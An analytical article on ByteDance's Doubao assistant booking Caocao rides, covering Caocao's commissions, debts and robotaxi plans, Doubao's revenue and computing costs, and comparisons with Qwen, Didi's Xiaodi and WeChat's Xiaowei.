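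The 829.4 million yuan Caocao paid to aggregators equals 89% of its gross profit for the half-year (revenue minus direct costs such as drivers' pay) and is more than twice its net loss of 379.8 million yuan. Other things being equal, Caocao would have broken even if it had paid the aggregators a little over half that amount.

In its annual results for 2025, CaoCao said it wanted a larger share of "organic traffic", meaning customers who come to it directly. To find them, it spent 69.3 million yuan on promotion, advertising and referral payments in the first half of 2026. That was up from 39.3 million a year earlier, but only about a twelfth of what it paid to aggregators.

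In its half-year results, CaoCao Inc. described Doubao as part of a move from standalone apps to "diversified intelligent entry points". An entry point is the app where someone first says what they need, and whoever runs that app can choose which company serves them. Doubao may bring CaoCao new customers, but they won't be organic traffic, because ByteDance runs the app.

Caocao can't easily outspend its rivals to attract passengers directly. At the end of June 2026 it had borrowings of 7.36 billion yuan, and its debts and other bills due within a year exceeded its short-term assets by 3.79 billion yuan. The company told investors that this "may cast significant doubt" on its ability to continue as a going concern, meaning a business that can keep paying its debts. Its directors still expected it to have enough money for the next twelve months, counting on further borrowing and a related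 company's promise of support. Geely already guarantees much of Caocao's debt, so sudden failure looks unlikely, but Caocao is poorly placed to fund a long price war.

Caocao's rapid expansion gives it another reason to want Doubao's users. It entered 59 cities in 2025 and 20 more in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to 215. In a new city, few people are likely to have its app, while many may already have Doubao. Caocao has benefited little from this so far, because none of the three launch cities is new to it.

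### Robotaxis

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, would remove Caocao's largest cost, driver pay, which now takes 81% of revenue. Caocao expects fully driverless operation to improve the economics of each trip considerably. The saving would be less than 81% of revenue, however, because many drivers pay for their own car and its charging out of their earnings. A robotaxi's owner would have to pay for both, as well as for remote staff and repairs.

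Caocao is still far from that scale. At the end of June 2026 it had 140 second-generation robotaxis in testing and operation, up from 90 when it published its annual results. Under its RoboX plan, it plans to have 100,000 by 2030, about 700 times as many. The plan depends on a third-generation vehicle designed for robotaxi work. Caocao exhibited the vehicle in Beijing and Hong Kong this year and expects mass production to begin in 2027.

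Caocao has also set aside little money for robotaxis so far. In February 2026, it raised about HK$383 million by selling new shares and earmarked HK$259.3 million for robotaxis, of which it had spent HK$41.7 million by the end of June. Spread over 100,000 vehicles, the earmarked money would come to less than HK$2,600 each. Nearly all of the money for a fleet that size would have to come from elsewhere, presumably Geely, lenders or other fleet owners.

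Some of Caocao's plans have little to do with Doubao, whose ride-booking works only in mainland China. Caocao has an agreement with a local partner, K2, to run robotaxis in Abu Dhabi, and it plans a ride-hailing joint venture in Hong Kong with Octopus, the payment-card company.

Chen argues in Yicai Global that people in China who get used to booking through an AI app will become customers for driverless cars. This argument seems weak, since passengers are more likely to worry about the car than about how they ordered it.

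A stronger reason is that robotaxis need steady demand, because the owner bears the loss when one stands empty, whereas the driver of an ordinary car bears most of it. A company that owned thousands of robotaxis would be in a much weaker position if nearly all its orders came from one or two aggregators. Even if Doubao brings in few rides now, it could be useful to Caocao if Caocao comes to own such a fleet.

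### A second intermediary

Chen's main argument for Caocao is that orders from AI apps will make it less dependent on the traditional aggregators. Wang warned in June of the opposite risk, that AI assistants could intercept passengers before they reach a ride-hailing app and turn the ride-hailing company into a plug-in inside another company's product. Both could happen if Caocao came to rely less on Amap and more on ByteDance.

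Whether that would leave Caocao better off depends on Doubao's fee and on where the passenger would otherwise have booked. If Doubao charged the 12% it charges on hotels, a rate used again only for illustration, the fee on an average order of 28.9 yuan would be about 3.5 yuan. An aggregator would have charged about 2.1 yuan at the rate worked out for 2024, so Caocao would lose about 1.4 yuan on each order that moved from an aggregator to Doubao. On an order that moved from Caocao's own app, it would lose the full 3.5 yuan, less the value of any coupon it no longer had to give.

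Even a 12% fee could be acceptable to Caocao on a ride it would not otherwise have had. Caocao keeps about 4.3 yuan of an average fare after paying the driver, and the fee would leave 0.9 yuan of that towards its other costs. If Doubao charged less than 7%, it would be cheaper than the aggregators, and Chen's view would be much easier to accept.

Caocao could also benefit from Doubao even if Doubao's fee were no lower than the aggregators'. Caocao gets most of its business through a few aggregators, so it can hardly refuse when they ask for higher fees. Another large source of orders would strengthen its position, but Doubao would have to supply a lot of them. Caocao handled 2.1 million orders a day in the first half of 2025, so 1% would be about 21,000 Doubao bookings a day, for now from only three cities.

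Unlike an aggregator, Doubao currently shows no rival's price next to Caocao's, so Caocao can charge its ordinary fare with less risk of losing the order to a cheaper car. Passengers have to open another app to find out whether they are overpaying. Doubao could add other suppliers, however, and if Didi joined, Caocao would have to compete on price inside Doubao too.

Chen also expects Caocao to learn from Doubao's users where and when people want to travel, and to use this to dispatch its cars more efficiently. However, aggregators don't give Caocao detailed information about individual passengers, so Doubao may not either. Caocao needs the start, the destination and the type of car for a booking. ByteDance may also have information from Doubao that the passenger is going to a birthday dinner and was comparing three restaurants an hour ago. ByteDance will learn more about these passengers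 than Caocao does unless it shares more than the booking requires.

Chen is therefore probably right that Doubao can reduce Caocao's reliance on aggregators, but there is little reason yet to think it will reduce Caocao's reliance on intermediaries overall. Caocao's results for the second half of 2026 will cover the first months after the launch, but they may not settle the matter. If Caocao pays ByteDance a commission and records it together with the commissions it pays to aggregators, investors will see only the total.

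## Why did ByteDance add rides to shopping and group-buying?

ByteDance has not said why it added rides to Doubao, but most Chinese commentators think the purpose is to get people used to spending money through the app. Doubao costs a great deal to run, and by June 2026 shopping and group-buying brought in very little. Rides are better suited to building that habit than to covering the shortfall, because commissions on them are unlikely to be large enough.

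### Shopping and vouchers

Doubao first connected to shopping in October 2025. Users could ask about a product and get information and links from Douyin's online shop, according to Cheng Zi in *Doubao prepares paid subscriptions as ByteDance seeks AI returns* (2026), an English version of a report by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. ByteDance also tested direct advertising on a small scale, but held back a wider release because of problems with the user experience. Since then, Doubao has answered the question first and then added a strip of product recommendations.

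In March 2026 ByteDance began testing payment inside Doubao. In Wang's example, a user asks for a good office mouse for about 100 yuan. Doubao searches a pool of products, gives advice and attaches links, and the user can order and pay without switching to Douyin. The product cards come from Douyin, according to Deep News' *ByteDance Accelerates AI Shopping Integration Amid Industry Pressure* (2026). So ByteDance already had the sellers, the catalogue and a way to take payment, and only had to connect them to the chat.

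Doubao then added Douyin's group-buying vouchers in May. Customers pay in advance for a discounted meal or service and redeem the voucher at the venue. The vouchers made rides a more natural addition, because customers have to travel to use them. Reporters have described this step in much less detail than the shopping test. Since rides launched in September, a user has in principle been able to choose a restaurant, buy a voucher and book a car in one conversation, but no published trial seems to have tried all three together.

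### Why rides are different

People take taxis often. China had 977 million ride-hailing orders in May 2026, or about 31.5 million a day, according to *滴滴、千问、豆包的AI打车入口暗战* (2026), an article by the technology column TrueView (正见TrueView). The article also claims, without giving a source, that users in the larger cities ride at least twice a week.

Rides are also cheap, at about 29 yuan for an average Caocao order, so users risk little by trying it once. They find out within minutes whether the assistant got the address right and a car is coming. The office mouse takes longer to arrive, and if it is poor, the buyer may not know whether to blame Doubao, the seller or the manufacturer.

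Whether people enjoy the task may be a more important difference. In *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%*, an article for the business outlet LatePost, Gao Honghao and Chen Jiahui (2026) argue that most people shop for pleasure and don't want to save time on it. They cite Huang Zheng, founder of the shopping platform Pinduoduo, who compared shopping to Disneyland, and add that few people would want an AI to visit Disneyland for them. This is a good objection to AI shopping, though it is weaker for printer paper than for clothes. It hardly applies to taxis, because almost nobody enjoys choosing one. Gao and Chen published six days before the ride test came to light and don't discuss rides, but their argument gives ByteDance a good reason to try them.

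The drawback is that another company provides the cars. Xiangxianzhi pointed out that Alibaba can connect its assistant to its own services, while Doubao has to rely on partners and work through more obstacles. One of these is probably that coupons didn't carry over from Caocao's app. ByteDance also gains less from a ride than from a sale through Doubao, because a ride brings a commission at most, while a sale brings both a commission and business for Douyin's shop.

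### The entry-point argument

Most commentators explain the move by calling Doubao an entry point. They reason that people will tell an assistant what they need before they open any other app, that the assistant will then choose which company serves them, and that the assistant's owner can sell that choice.

The premise about habit is the least certain. Wang argues that searching for information and generating text don't hold users for long, so ByteDance wants them to get used to asking for things in words instead of pressing buttons. But asking in words saves little effort on a routine trip. Even TrueView, which describes the contest over entry points as important, concedes that AI hailing mostly saves a few taps, some typing and the trouble of switching between apps to compare prices. Doubao users still have to switch apps to compare prices, because Doubao offers only Caocao's cars.

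Users seem more likely to make a habit of booking rides in Doubao when they haven't decided where to go. Someone who asks Doubao for a quiet restaurant near a friend's office is already in the app when they need a ride, and would have to find the restaurant again in Didi. For the daily ride to work, a taxi app that remembers the address is probably just as quick.

Doubao already chooses the supplier for rides, though only because it has just one, Caocao. TrueView describes this change as a transfer of power, because passengers used to choose which app got the order, and now they state what they want and the assistant allocates the order. Passengers can still refuse and open another app within seconds if Caocao's nearest car is far away or its fare is a third higher than elsewhere. Doubao's power over the choice therefore depends on how rarely people check other apps. That power may be greater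 when people buy an office mouse, since hundreds of products are nearly the same, than when they book a taxi and can see the waiting time on the screen.

There is better evidence that the choice can be sold, since merchants already pay commissions on goods bought through Doubao, and hotels have paid a fee since August. But Cheng asks whether people will still trust an assistant's recommendations once paid placement affects them. Some merchants already adapt what they publish so that language models rank it higher, a practice called generative engine optimization. A passenger who suspects Doubao suggests whoever pays most has a reason to go back to comparing apps. ByteDance's caution over advertising in 2025 suggests it takes this risk seriously.

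OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods inside ChatGPT, is a discouraging precedent. OpenAI launched it in September 2025 and cancelled it the following March. Cheng gives no reason for the cancellation, and thinks Doubao is better placed because it has Douyin's shop behind it. Doubao has no such advantage for rides.

### The taxi subsidies of 2014

Commentators who expect rides to change people's habits often point to 2014, when Didi and a rival taxi app, Kuaidi, were spending heavily on subsidies with backing from Tencent and Alibaba. Tencent wanted people to link a bank card to WeChat, its messaging app, but most had no obvious reason to until doing so got them a discounted taxi. On 7 February 2014, the first working day after the Spring Festival holiday, Didi's orders reached 2.62 million, and passengers paid for more than two million of them through WeChat, according to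 TrueView. According to the same column, the subsidies ran to billions of yuan and helped spread mobile payment across the country.

TrueView expects rides to do the same for AI assistants. Many people still think of these assistants as tools for writing or idle chat, and ordering a car with one sentence shows them that assistants can do more. As with WeChat, rides would come first, and ByteDance would hope to sell users meals, tickets and hotel rooms afterwards.

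The comparison with 2014 has several weaknesses. Passengers got the discount then, whereas the only reported bonus in the June test went to the driver. Without a discount, a passenger who already has a taxi app has little reason to try Doubao for the same trip.

People also had to link a bank card only once, and after that obstacle they could pay by phone in any shop that accepted it. A first ride through Doubao sets up much less, perhaps a location permission and a payment setting. It may make the user more willing to ask for something else, but it doesn't remove a comparable obstacle.

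Costs also differ, because an extra mobile payment costs the payment company almost nothing, while every conversation with an assistant uses computing power. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026) applies this point to a more recent precedent, the Spring Festival promotions of February 2026. Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan on free food, shopping and entertainment for users of its Qwen assistant, and Doubao was the exclusive AI partner of the state broadcaster's holiday gala. Doubao's daily users peaked at 145 million. Yicai Global reports that traffic to the assistants soon faded and few new users stayed.

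That conclusion is too pessimistic about Doubao, at least on user numbers. Gao and Chen put its daily users at more than 200 million by mid-year, well above the holiday peak, though the two counts may use different methods. But the promotions did not show that people who come for a free drink go on to buy things through an assistant at full price.

### What Doubao earns and what it costs

In the first half of 2026, Doubao earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to Gao and Chen. Its users bought about 10 million yuan of goods a day, or 0.05 yuan for each of its 200 million daily users. If the average order were 50 yuan, which is a guess, about one user in a thousand would have bought something on a given day.

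Cheng reports a more encouraging figure from an unnamed source, a conversion rate above 3% for "users who click product cards and finish viewing product detail pages". This could mean that more than 3% of people who see a card open it and read the page, or that more than 3% of those who read the page go on to buy. Only the second would measure sales. The same source said users had become more receptive to AI shopping recommendations since April.

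A sale through Doubao may not be a new sale for ByteDance. Chinese coverage in June cited a QuestMobile figure of about 330 million people who used both Doubao and Douyin, which is most of the 382 million who used Doubao in May. Many of them could have bought the same product in Douyin. The overlap makes it easy to introduce Douyin's goods to Doubao's users, but it leaves Doubao fewer new customers to win. Rides have an advantage because earning a commission from Caocao would not reduce Douyin's sales.

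The app's costs are less certain. Gao and Chen estimated from public prices and usage patterns that it used tens of millions of yuan of computing power a day in May, excluding model training. Text costs a few fen per person per day. Reasoning, voice, images and video cost several times as much, and sometimes dozens of times as much.

Other estimates vary widely. A DoNews article carried by Phoenix cited the research firm Xsignal's figure of about 8 billion yuan a year, or 22 million a day, and said that a calculation based on tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) could give more than 30 billion a year. But the token count covers the whole Doubao family of models, including use by other businesses, so the app can't account for all of the larger sum. The count rose from 120 trillion tokens a day in March to 180 trillion in June, according to DoNews' *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (2026).

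A reasonable round estimate of the app's cost is 30 million yuan a day. The table shows roughly how large each source of income would have to be to cover that cost on its own. The ride fee of 3.5 yuan is again 12% of an average Caocao fare, which is the rate ByteDance charges hotels. The shopping commission is 10%, the highest rate consistent with the LatePost figures.

| Source of income | Needed to cover 30 million yuan a day | For comparison |
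|---|---|---|
| Ride commissions of 3.5 yuan | 8.6 million rides a day | Caocao's 2.1 million a day in early 2025 |
| Shopping commissions of 10% | 300 million yuan of sales a day | About 10 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Subscriptions at 68 yuan a month | 13 million subscribers | 6.6% of Doubao's daily users |

On these numbers, rides can't cover Doubao's assumed cost, because that would take more than a quarter of all ride-hailing orders in China. Even if every Caocao passenger booked through Doubao, ByteDance would collect about 7 million yuan a day. That is many times what Doubao was earning in June, but less than a quarter of the assumed cost.

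The costs look more manageable per user. Someone who only types costs ByteDance perhaps 5 fen a day, or about 1.5 yuan a month, so a 3.5-yuan fee from one ride would cover two months of chat. Averaged across all daily users, including those who talk to Doubao or send it pictures, ByteDance would need about 1.3 rides a month per user to cover its costs. Many people in Beijing take that many taxis, but Doubao's users also include children, people in small towns and people who drive.

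Getting enough people to subscribe would also be difficult. ByteDance introduced paid plans in late June at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. Basic functions remain free, and DoNews reports that subscribers pay for demanding functions such as office tasks and an "expert mode". Cheng calculates that 6.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying in early 2026, three years after OpenAI began charging. Doubao would need a similar share in China, where Gao and Chen say ByteDance itself helped people get used to free novels, dramas and music. Subscribers also tend to use the functions that are most expensive to run, so Doubao would need more than 13 million of them.

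ByteDance apparently didn't expect a quick return. According to Cheng's source, it planned to use subsidies to send Doubao's users to Douyin's shop in the third quarter of 2026, and saw the year's work as preparation for income in 2027 and later. The company would not judge Doubao in 2026 by the share of users who paid. The revenue figures from June are therefore a poor guide to whether the plan will work, and no newer ones seem to have come out.

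### Have people formed the habit?

On the day of the September launch, the analyst Chen Liteng told Lu that one of Doubao's weaknesses was that people were not yet in the habit of hailing cars through AI and would need time to form it. Chen listed its strengths as its ability to understand ordinary speech, its large number of users and its links with Douyin's local services.

Public data don't include the number of orders, so they neither confirm nor refute this, and nobody outside the two companies knows how many passengers took a second ride. The average user opens Doubao often enough to have it in mind when they need a car, but QuestMobile's count of those visits includes visits for homework questions and translations.

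Chen's doubt was almost certain to be right on launch day, because only some people in two cities had been able to try the service before then. Repeat use would be the best test. If people who booked one ride in September booked most of their later rides through Doubao too, without a discount, that would be good evidence for the entry-point argument. A large number of first rides would be much weaker evidence, because people might book them out of curiosity.

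### What ByteDance did next

While it added consumer services to Doubao, ByteDance also turned to business customers, who are more used to paying. Gao and Chen reported in June that the company was already moving resources from mass-market products to business services, after senior executives visited the American AI company Anthropic. On 25 August it launched Doubao Work, an office assistant that can break a job into steps and, with permission, operate software on the user's computer. Yicai Global describes the launch as part of a wider shift to office products among Chinese internet companies after their expensive consumer campaigns, though it notes that Chinese firms are also less used to paying for software.

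On 24 November ByteDance returned to personal errands with Xiaodou (小豆), a separate, invitation-only assistant app. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly tests standalone Doubao personal assistant app* (2026), ByteDance had tested the project internally as Spell, and earlier reports attributed it to the team behind the Doubao phone assistant. Phoenix lists six uses for the app: finding information, schedules, local services, shopping and returns, health reminders and office work. Xiaodou has a free plan, and its paid plans cost the same as Doubao's.

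Xiaodou extends the entry-point argument, because the user doesn't always have to state a need. *豆包个人AI助理产品"小豆"开启邀请制公测* (Ziniu News 紫牛新闻, 2026) describes an official demonstration in which the app records when the user opened a bag of cat food, estimates how much is left and offers to buy more. If the user agrees, it places the order and sets a reminder for the following month. With access to the user's Douyin account, it can also point out price drops and group-buying vouchers that are about to expire. This approach suits cat food much better than clothes, since few people browse for cat food. A voucher reminder could also lead naturally to offering a ride, but the launch coverage doesn't mention taxis.

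Xiaodou can also phone restaurants, hotels and shops, but an early trial went badly. In an article carried by Phoenix on 28 November, a writer for the technology column Keji Hu (科技狐) described asking it to find out whether a restaurant needed a booking and accepted group-buying vouchers. The restaurant hung up on discovering that the caller was an AI, and a second one answered but said nothing. Xiaodou reported the failure and supplied the phone number so that the writer could call instead. Two calls are a tiny sample, but they illustrate an advantage of the arrangement with Caocao, which has agreed to take Doubao's orders through its software rather than by phone.

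Few people can use Xiaodou so far. Each new user gets one invitation code to pass on, and people have been reselling the codes online. ByteDance calls the app exploratory and says its abilities will gradually move into Doubao, where they would reach hundreds of millions of people. It gave no timetable for that or for opening Xiaodou to everyone, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026).

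## How do other companies let people hail a car through AI?

By the time Doubao's ride-hailing test came to light on 22 June 2026, Alibaba had offered rides in its Qwen assistant for three months, and Didi already had an assistant in its own app. Tencent had just begun testing one in WeChat that could call a Didi. Passengers use all of these in much the same way, by giving a destination and confirming an offer. The services differ in which company runs each part of the booking, which affects how many cars the passenger can choose from and what can go wrong.

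| Service | Start | Conversation | Map | Cars | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao app | Test in June 2026, launch on 9 September | ByteDance | Probably Caocao | Caocao | In Doubao |
| Qwen | 23 March 2026 | Alibaba | Amap, owned by Alibaba | Several ride companies, through Amap | In Qwen |
| Xiaodi | In Didi's main app since March 2026 | Didi | Probably Didi | Didi | Probably in Didi's app |
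| Xiaowei, in WeChat | Limited test since June 2026 | Tencent | Unclear | Didi | Probably in Didi's mini-program |
| Doubao phone assistant | 14 September 2026 | ByteDance | Probably the ride company | Caocao first | Unclear |

### Qwen and Amap

When Alibaba first connected Qwen to Amap in December 2025, Qwen showed travel options as cards in the chat, but passengers had to open Amap to book a car. According to Caixin's *Alibaba's Qwen Launches AI Ride-Hailing Feature to Rival Didi* (2026), the version of 23 March lets them choose a type of car, schedule the trip and pay without leaving Qwen. Lu adds that they can put extra stops on the route, but doesn't mention stops or advance booking when describing Doubao in the same article.

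Amap gives Qwen a map and a choice of suppliers, both of which Doubao lacks. Wang explains that Qwen draws directly on the cars of the many companies that take orders through Amap. When a passenger names a place, Qwen can look it up in Amap's map. Alibaba owns both Qwen and Amap, so it can correct both the model and the map if the pickup point is wrong.

The map also helps people who haven't decided where to go. When Alibaba announced the first version, it said users could upload a photo or file and Qwen would recognise the location. It also said Qwen used Amap's ranking of restaurants and hotels in its recommendations. TrueView gives the example of someone who wants hotpot in a certain shopping district at seven in the evening, for whom Qwen could find the restaurant, buy the voucher, book the car and suggest something to do afterwards.

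Cheshi calls Qwen's design a closed loop because Alibaba handles everything from interpreting the request to taking the payment. But the cars belong to outside drivers and ride companies, probably including Caocao, that also take orders elsewhere.

Alibaba does not appear to have published how many rides people have booked through Qwen. It said people downloaded Qwen more than 30 million times in the 23 days after its public beta began on 17 November 2025, before Qwen had any link to Amap. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page gives a figure of nearly 140 million by the end of February, described in one place as orders and in another as people who had placed orders. That figure covers food and shopping during the holiday giveaways and predates ride booking by several weeks.

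The same summary puts Qwen's monthly users at more than 300 million in February, while QuestMobile counted little more than half that in May. The two counts may use different methods, but a drop that large fits the reports that few of the holiday's new users stayed.

### Didi's Xiaodi

Didi first used the name Xiaodi on 10 June 2025 for a business-travel agent that booked flights and hotels, according to Yicai Global (2025). Didi began public tests of a ride-hailing assistant under that name in September 2025 and added it to its main app in March 2026. Wang sees this as a defensive move. Didi already has the passengers and the cars, and wants people to keep opening its app instead of asking another company's assistant for a ride.

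Xiaodi's main advantage is that it can influence which driver comes. Phoenix's *滴滴在WAIC披露AI打车新进展* (2026) reports how Liu Jiaqi, who heads Didi's AI applications, described the method at a conference in Shanghai in July. If a passenger says they are taking an elderly relative to hospital or bringing a mother home after childbirth, Xiaodi turns this into requirements for the type of car, the smoothness of the driving and the state of the cabin. It has more than 90 tags for such requirements. Didi also tags its drivers, and its dispatch software uses the drivers' tags when assigning the order.

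Didi's tags include one for a large boot, according to *滴滴2026Q1财报*, a report on Didi's first-quarter results by Xin Yue (心月, 2026). That tag would help KrASIA's family of six with their luggage. Caocao offered Doubao nothing like these tags in June.

Each tag a passenger asks for leaves fewer matching drivers, though. If one nearby driver in five has the tag for smooth driving, and one in five has a large boot, only about one in 25 will have both, assuming the two are unrelated. The passenger then waits longer or accepts a worse match. Liu said Xiaodi weighs preferences against the speed of getting a car, but Phoenix's report doesn't explain how, or whether passengers find out when Xiaodi drops one of their conditions.

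Didi says that satisfaction in its main ride-hailing situations rose by nearly 10 percentage points after the system went live. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the report gives no starting level, survey method or comparison group. Didi also says that people born after 2000 make up more than 40% of those who hail rides with AI. Without the total number of users, this share doesn't show how widely the product is used.

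Didi also has a commercial reason to offer the tags. Drivers who take its premium orders earn 5–20% more per hour, according to the first-quarter results, and a passenger who asks for a quiet, roomy car is a good candidate for a premium ride. Yicai's *新增7成高价值订单正在改变司机收入* (2026), a promotional article, lists AI-customised hailing among the ways Didi finds such orders. It reports that Didi's average order in China rose just under 4% this year, from 24.18 to 25.08 yuan, but does not separate Xiaodi's contribution from the effect of the new types of car.

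Didi has its own assistant, but in the first quarter it also opened a ride-hailing "Skill", a package of functions that other companies' AI systems can use to order a Didi.

### Didi inside WeChat

Tencent has the most important of the other systems. On 8 June 2026, it opened WeChat's AI service to mini-program developers. Didi was among the first testers, along with Meituan, Trip.com and Tongcheng Travel (Caixin, *WeChat Opens AI Agent Ecosystem for Food Orders and Flight Bookings*, 2026). The assistant can use developers' services only with their permission (Cheng Yu, *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers*, 2026).

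Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *微信AI这一步，正在重排中国AI的入口战* (2026) describes two ways for companies to connect their mini-programs to Tencent's assistant. In automatic mode, the developer lets Tencent read the mini-program's source code to work out how the pages fit together, and the assistant then operates them. In developer mode, the company builds functions specifically for the assistant, and Tencent assesses them before use. Huxiu considers automatic mode cheap and quick but harder to keep stable, and developer mode more expensive but better for transactions. Didi hasn't said which it uses, but it has good reason to choose developer mode because a mistake could send a driver to the wrong street.

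In a company statement carried by the business site Caijing (财经网) in *滴滴率先接入微信AI生态* (2026), Didi said passengers would be able to call its Express, Premier and discount cars. The assistant would recommend one based on distance, urgency and the passenger's preferences. Didi would later add car-pooling with private drivers and drivers hired to drive the passenger's own car. TMTPost's *DiDi Integrates Ride-Hailing Network into WeChat AI Agent Ecosystem* (2026) also reports this plan.

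Some WeChat users found the assistant, Xiaowei (小微), in their app on 20 June, two days before the news about Doubao. Li Jiayi (李佳怡) of the STAR Market Daily (科创板日报) reported in *微信“小微”来了！* (2026) that Xiaowei runs on several models, including Tencent's own and DeepSeek's.

Zhen Qin (甄芹) of the Southern Metropolis Daily in Guangzhou describes a more detailed trial in *实测微信AI“小微”* (2026). In one message, Zhen asked Xiaowei, WeChat's AI, to order a coffee, book a taxi from exit C of Kecun metro station to the newspaper's office, and ask a friend whether the delivery had arrived. Xiaowei split the message into three tasks. The newspaper's name matched several places, including an arts park and an address on a main avenue, so Xiaowei asked which one Zhen meant. It then put the taxi mini-program into the conversation. Each task needed a final confirmation.

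Doubao didn't ask such a question about Wudaokou, but it was choosing between exits of the same station. The two trials therefore don't show that either assistant is better at asking when it needs to.

A passenger in WeChat therefore finishes booking in a mini-program that appears inside the chat. Didi keeps its own page without taking the passenger out of Tencent's app. Coupons may carry over more easily than in Doubao because the page and the account belong to Didi, but Zhen did not follow the taxi order as far as payment.

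Zhen reports that Xiaowei doesn't read the screen or simulate taps, and that every request uses a standard protocol with "double authorisation", presumably from the user and the company providing the service. This seems to conflict with an automatic mode that operates ordinary pages, but Xiaowei probably works from the code behind the pages instead of an image of them.

Tencent could give Didi a much larger audience than ByteDance has given Caocao. WeChat, including its overseas version, had 1.432 billion monthly users at the end of March, more than three times QuestMobile's September count for Doubao. But few of them can use Xiaowei, which was still in limited testing on 28 October according to TMTPost's (钛媒体) *小微灰度的第130天*. The same article quotes a rule that the assistant can't recommend or use a mini-program that hasn't connected to it, which gives ride companies a strong reason to join.

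### The Doubao phone assistant

ByteDance's second way of booking a car is a phone assistant that works from the operating system. It appeared as a technical preview in December 2025, and the consumer version followed on 14 September 2026. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma Tong, 2026) reports the company's example, in which the user asks for a car to the office and the assistant confirms the usual address, selects a type of car and starts the order.

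The assistant can carry out such a request in two ways. It can use functions that another company has opened to it, which is probably how it reaches Caocao, the first ride-hailing company to connect. It can also use simulated taps, a feature still in beta, to operate an app through the same screen a person would use. It reads the screen, finds the right button, presses it and reads the screen again. To book a taxi, it might have to open the app, close an advertisement, type the destination, pick the right match, choose a car and press the last button.

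Simulated taps can work in an app without its developer's help, so the assistant could in theory book a Didi without an agreement between Didi and ByteDance. However, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026), apps can use a protocol called SAEP to limit automated operation, and ByteDance says it will respect a refusal. No published list shows which ride-hailing apps have refused.

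The first phone with the consumer version, the nubia NaviX Ultra, was due to go on sale on 16 September, so the phone assistant starts with far fewer potential users than the Doubao app. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Ma Tong that the assistant was "more of an enhancement" than a product that would change the industry, and that its future depended partly on deeper integration with apps. If so, ByteDance needs partners for the phone assistant nearly as much as for the Doubao chat.

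Other phone makers ask for permission first. In June, Tencent began working with them on a protocol that lets a phone's assistant pass a request to WeChat, according to Caixin's *Tencent Opens WeChat to Handset Makers' AI Assistants* (2026). Honor is the first brand involved. The functions reported so far are calls and messages. If Tencent added rides, a request could go from the phone maker to Tencent and then to Didi before it reached a driver.

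### Outside China

American companies have tried the same two approaches. In October 2025, OpenAI named Uber among the partners whose apps would come to ChatGPT, an integration that relies on an agreed connection. In February 2026, Google announced that Gemini would operate a few ride and delivery apps on some Android phones, which is closer to simulated taps. Both announcements described early versions, so they are a poor guide to how the services work now, including whether a passenger can finish booking in the chat or must confirm in the ride company's app.

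### Agreed connections and simulated taps

Booking a car through an API is more dependable than simulating taps in the taxi app, partly because redesigning the app's pages doesn't affect the API, but could stop every tap-based booking until the assistant learned the new layout. Simulated taps also involve more steps, and each can fail. If a booking takes 15 taps and the assistant gets each one right 98% of the time, it will complete only 74% of bookings without a mistake. Four API calls with the same success rate would give 92%. These rates are invented, and a good assistant would notice and correct some of its errors.

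An assistant can use an API only if the other company consents, and the passenger gets only the features that company has chosen to include. In June, Caocao's arrangement with Doubao did not include Caocao's coupons or a filter for women drivers.

Simulated taps could be cheaper for the passenger, because an assistant that operates Caocao's own app uses the passenger's account and coupons. In Cheshi's comparison, it would presumably have found the lower fare. It could also open Didi and report which company was cheaper. A ride company that wants to avoid a price war has a reason to refuse this access, so simulated taps may fail in the cases where they would help passengers most.

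In WeChat's automatic mode, the developer has to consent but doesn't have to build anything. The assistant can read the structure of the page instead of guessing it from a screenshot, so this mode should break less often than simulated taps, although no test has compared the two.

### One supplier or several

An aggregator can offer more cars than a single company, but how much this helps depends on why cars are scarce. Suppose each of five companies has a free car nearby half the time. If their shortages were unrelated, a passenger who could use all five would get a car 97% of the time, compared with 50% for a passenger who could use only one.

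In a rainstorm, all five companies run out of cars together. Many drivers also work for more than one platform, so the same car can appear in several companies' counts. Qwen's advantage over Doubao is therefore probably greatest in a quiet suburb on an ordinary afternoon, when Caocao has no driver nearby but another company does. A supplier as large as Didi may also have as many free cars as several small ones combined.

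Competition on price is a more reliable benefit of an aggregator, although ride companies may pass some of the aggregator's fee on to passengers.

### Will ride companies become interchangeable?

TrueView argues that Didi could lose most of its power if people get used to asking an assistant for a car. Passengers would stop caring which company's car came, and Didi would become a background supplier, much as banks did when people began paying through WeChat and Alipay. Didi would then have little control over its prices and couldn't easily sell passengers anything else. TrueView sees Xiaodi as Didi's attempt to prevent this.

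Wang takes nearly the opposite view. Assistants still depend on available cars, and once every assistant is good enough at conversation, Wang expects the winners to be the companies with accurate location data and the ability to dispatch cars.

Ride shortages during the Spring Festival of February 2026 support Wang's point about scarce cars. People in many regions had trouble getting a ride, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), and the platforms paid drivers to keep working. Didi set aside 1.1 billion yuan for this, and T3 Mobility, a smaller rival, set aside more than 400 million. Alibaba's giveaways in Qwen during the same holiday attracted attention but could not increase the number of cars available.

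However, Alibaba's map app, Amap, was also spending money to attract drivers. It let them work commission-free for up to 264 hours and added 2–10 yuan to fares at busy times, all of which went to the driver. An intermediary can evidently influence how many cars are available even if it owns none. Wang's other point, about accurate maps, also favours Alibaba at least as much as the ride companies, because Alibaba owns Amap. Wang's argument is much stronger against ByteDance, which has neither a map nor a way to pay drivers directly.

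Didi's orders show no sign of damage so far. Phoenix's *滴滴Q3营收增12.2%、调整后净利骤降89%，国际业务亏损扩大是主因* (2026) reports that Didi handled 40.9 million orders a day in China in the third quarter, 6.8% more than a year earlier and the fifteenth quarter of growth in a row. The increase alone, about 2.6 million a day, is larger than Caocao's whole business in early 2025. Didi's adjusted profit fell by 89%, but Phoenix attributes this to losses abroad. (Didi's count must include more kinds of trip than the national figure of 31.5 million ride-hailing orders a day in May, so the two can't give its market share.)

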